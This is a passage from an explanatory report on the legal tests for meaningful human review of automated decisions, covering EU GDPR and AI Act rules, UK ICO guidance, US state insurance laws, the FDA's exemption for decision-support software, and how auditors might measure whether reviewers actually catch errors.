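An "advisory only" label is weak protection under this test because the result depends on how people use the output. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judgment rests on a factual finding about how lenders used the scores. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank and as background information at another.

How often people agree with an output is an imperfect measure of how much they depend on it. In the invented benefits office, 950 of 1,000 drafts are right. A caseworker who signs everything agrees with 100% of them, while one who catches 60% of the errors and accepts every correct draft agrees with 97%. An inspector who looked only at agreement would struggle to tell them apart. The inspector would learn more from what each caseworker did with the wrong drafts, or whether she looked at anything besides the draft.

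German courts have disagreed about who must prove that a credit score was decisive. LG Nürnberg-Fürth's *Reine Scorewerterstellung und -weitergabe stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung dar*, a regional court judgment from January 2025, holds that producing and passing on a score is not in itself an automated decision. The recipient must have relied on the score solely or decisively, without considering other information, so a court has to examine each use. Three months later, LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) presumed that scores decisively influence the decisions of a company that pays for them, unless someone proves otherwise. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a court in Bamberg likewise accepted commercial use and letters from banks as evidence, and held that the score need not be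 the only reason for a decision.

The presumption seems fairer to applicants, who can't see how a bank reached its decision. But paying for a score shows only that the bank finds it useful, so the bank should have a realistic chance to show that its staff weigh other evidence.

An Austrian case is closer to the benefits office, because a public body used its own system. Austria's employment service had built software to assess jobseekers' prospects, and its internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the country's highest administrative court, the data-protection authority objected that these guidelines weren't binding and that advisers might sometimes rely on the profile alone. The court sent the case back for a fresh review. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025)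 reports that the lower court then found the system lawful and confirmed that advisers kept full authority to decide. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) later restated the general test, under which profiling is itself a decision if it decisively guides what someone else does.

When an output counts as a decision, the organisation must also explain it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and must submit any trade secrecy claim to an authority or court. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes a November 2025 ruling by the Wiesbaden court that had referred the SCHUFA case. The court required an individual explanation of the factors and weights behind one consumer's score of 85.96%.

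Regulators have a simpler case when nobody reviews an output. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority announced a fine of about €825 million against Uber, whose software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair said, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The complaints came from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has since stopped the practice and appealed the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

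### The EU AI Act's oversight duty

Article 22 concerns decisions that organisations have made. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead governs how suppliers build high-risk systems, a category that includes software for deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reproduce the article in full. The supplier must provide the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

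- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 mentions automation bias particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations, so it doesn't treat advisory outputs as safe merely because a person makes the decision. But it calls only for awareness of the bias, so a supplier could satisfy the wording with a training slide that doesn't change anyone's behaviour. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice lowered physicians' scores even though they had received AI training.

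The rule is more specific for software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Meanwhile, a European benefits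 office still has to comply with Article 22.

### AI-written text for the public

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Under it, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

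If a European benefits office published a web page explaining a new income limit, the page would probably fall under this rule. The office could leave out the disclosure if an employee had reviewed the page and the office took responsibility for it. The rule wouldn't cover a denial letter to one applicant, because the letter doesn't inform the public.

Mackay (2026) describes the necessary review as "substantive" in *Human oversight the real safeguard as AI content rules come into effect*. Article 50 doesn't use that word, and it sets no standard for how thorough the review must be or how many errors it must catch. Deloitte's Australian report might well have qualified under Article 50 if EU law had applied, because staff reviewed the AI's output, though they missed the invented sources, and the firm put its name on the result.

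Technical marks in a text can't show whether a person reviewed it. Text from supported Claude models now carries an invisible watermark that survives copying and some editing. The watermark shows that the model was involved at some point but not what a person did to the text afterwards, so a regulator would still need the publisher's records.

### The UK's test

The UK has moved away from the EU's ban. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been able to make significant decisions this way, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person review it. These safeguards don't apply if the organisation's staff are meaningfully involved in the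 decision.

Under *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, a reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect it. She should also be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. The organisation should keep a record of her involvement. Designing the software or entering the data it processes doesn't count as review.

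The review also has to happen before the decision takes effect. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human *involvement*, which takes place during decision-making, from human *intervention*, a review that a person can request afterwards. If a caseworker corrected an automatic denial after the applicant appealed, the original denial would still have been solely automated.

Under the draft guidance, spot checks aren't enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. A benefits office could check 59 automatic denials without finding an error and have good evidence that its error rate was below 5%, but every unchecked denial would still legally count as solely automated. The State of Oregon is more permissive about repetitive work. Under its policy, sampling may be sufficient review when AI reads text from scanned documents. That is sensible for filing, but sampling could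 miss a misread digit on a pay stub, which can decide a benefits case.

ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* also examines how employers use software that scores job applicants. It reports that most employers thought the software only supported their decisions because a manager made the final selection. In one case study, the manager had been trained to review every candidate, but concentrated on those marked "green" and only glanced at those marked "red" before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Only the successful candidates therefore received a real review, whereas a rule based on harm would require one for the rejected candidates.

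Approvals can also count as significant decisions, since the draft guidance lists both approving and refusing a benefit. An office that relied on Anthropic's exception for favourable decisions would still have to provide the UK safeguards. The parallel rule for law enforcement is narrower, because *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, refers to an *adverse* legal effect.

The guidance is not yet final. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says it will inform a statutory code of practice, and in November ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

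### California's privacy rules and insurance denials

California's privacy regulator has written a similar test for businesses, with duties that start on 1 January 2027. The rules cover software that fully or substantially replaces human decision-making in lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They don't apply if the person deciding knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must generally give notice, explain the decision on request and offer a way to opt out. A county SNAP office is a public body, so these rules don't apply to it.

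Some US states go further for health insurance by reserving certain decisions for clinicians. Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician who is competent in the specific medical issue may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review such denials personally, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

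The two states' laws let insurers approve care automatically. They also identify who is responsible for a denial more clearly than the general privacy tests do. But a doctor can sign a denial without reading the file. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, saying the process sped up payment and didn't deny anyone care. These events came before both laws, but neither law sets a minimum time for a review.

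| Test | Competence | Authority | Information | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 (regulators' guidelines) | Competent to change the decision | Can change it | All relevant data | No minimum | How far and at what stage people are involved |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Training, and knowledge of the system's limits | Can override or stop the system | Can interpret the output | No minimum | Automatic system logs, under other articles |
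| UK draft guidance | Trained and qualified | Can alter the decision | Relevant data and factors | No minimum, but before the decision takes effect | How the person was involved |
| California privacy rules | Can interpret and use the output | Can make or change the decision | The output and other relevant information | No minimum | Not part of the definition |
| California insurance law | Licensed and competent in the medical issue | Only a clinician can deny care | Doctor's recommendation, patient's history and circumstances | No minimum | Clinical reasons and the name of the responsible clinician |

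It makes sense that there is no minimum time, because comparing two dates takes seconds and reading a family's history may take an hour. The closest thing to a time standard is in *Human review*, an audit toolkit in which the ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time for each task. An inspector could at least compare the number of decisions with the hours staff worked, which would have been enough to raise questions about a rate of 1.2 seconds per case.

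### The FDA's test for decision-support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, and one exemption depends on whether a professional can review the output. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
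2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

A program that reads mammograms fails the first condition even if it explains its results clearly. A language model that suggests diagnoses to a physician from typed notes could meet all four. In its guidance, the FDA recommends that such software describe its method, the data behind it and its test results in plain language, and flag missing patient information. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify, because the professional may not have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

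The FDA relaxed part of its guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version didn't exempt software from the device rules if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, which encouraged developers to present a list of options. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues suggests that the change removed little protection, since radiologists who saw a ranked list often followed its first choice when it was wrong.

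Software for patients can't use the exemption because it fails the third condition. A physician who sees that a recommendation rests on a certain guideline and a kidney test can judge whether the guideline fits the patient. Most patients can't make that judgment, so the same information leaves them less able to reject a wrong answer. The FDA still leaves many low-risk health products alone, and whether a chatbot counts as a device depends largely on what its maker intends it for.

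The fourth condition is harder to apply to language models than to older software that follows fixed rules. Relins and Birks argue that a model's stated reasons often don't match the process that produced its answer. The most useful basis is therefore something the physician can check without the model, such as the guideline and the patient's test results. Even then, the exemption requires that she be able to review the basis, but doesn't require her to do it.

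### Testing compliance by paperwork or by performance

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test whether human oversight meets the AI Act's requirements. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Alternatively, researchers can observe overseers at work and measure how often they detect and correct wrong outputs.

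Checklists are cheap, and small organisations can use them without hiring psychologists. They also suit some requirements that an experiment wouldn't test, such as whether a reviewer has the power to reject a letter. A supervisor without that power could catch 90% of errors in an experiment and still protect no one. For many uses, the State of Oregon accepts an existing step, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, as enough to show that someone reviewed the output. It sets more detailed requirements for higher-risk uses.

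A signature shows that someone accepted responsibility, but not that they looked for errors. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant and an organisation could justify its choices afterwards. Measured tests avoid this problem, but they need specialist staff, may not carry over between workplaces, and may need repeating whenever the software or staff change. They also need a correct answer for comparison, which is often missing when the question is whether a decision was fair.

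Under the regulator's toolkit, organisations should log each time a reviewer overrides the AI and why, and should set target accuracy rates for the system. They can also run "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information. An override log alone is hard to interpret, because a reviewer who never overrides the AI may have an excellent model or may not be reading its output.

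A small test could expose reviewers who approve everything. Suppose an inspector plants 20 wrong drafts and requires a supervisor to catch at least eight. A supervisor who catches 60% of errors on average would pass about 98% of the time. One who catches 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's testers, would pass about 0.3% of the time. Twenty drafts are enough to tell these two supervisors apart, though too few to measure a catch rate precisely. The inspector would also have to include correct drafts, because a supervisor who rejected everything would otherwise pass.

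No law in the table sets such a pass mark. Regulators may be reluctant to choose one because they would have to say openly how many errors a lawful review may miss. Without a pass mark, a review that catches one error in seven can satisfy the same checklist as a review that catches six in seven.

Measured performance can't replace records either, because rights such as those in Article 22 belong to individuals. The applicant with the misread pay stub gains little from learning that her caseworker catches 80% of errors on average. To show that nobody really reviewed her case, she needs a record made at the time of whether the caseworker opened the pay stub before signing.
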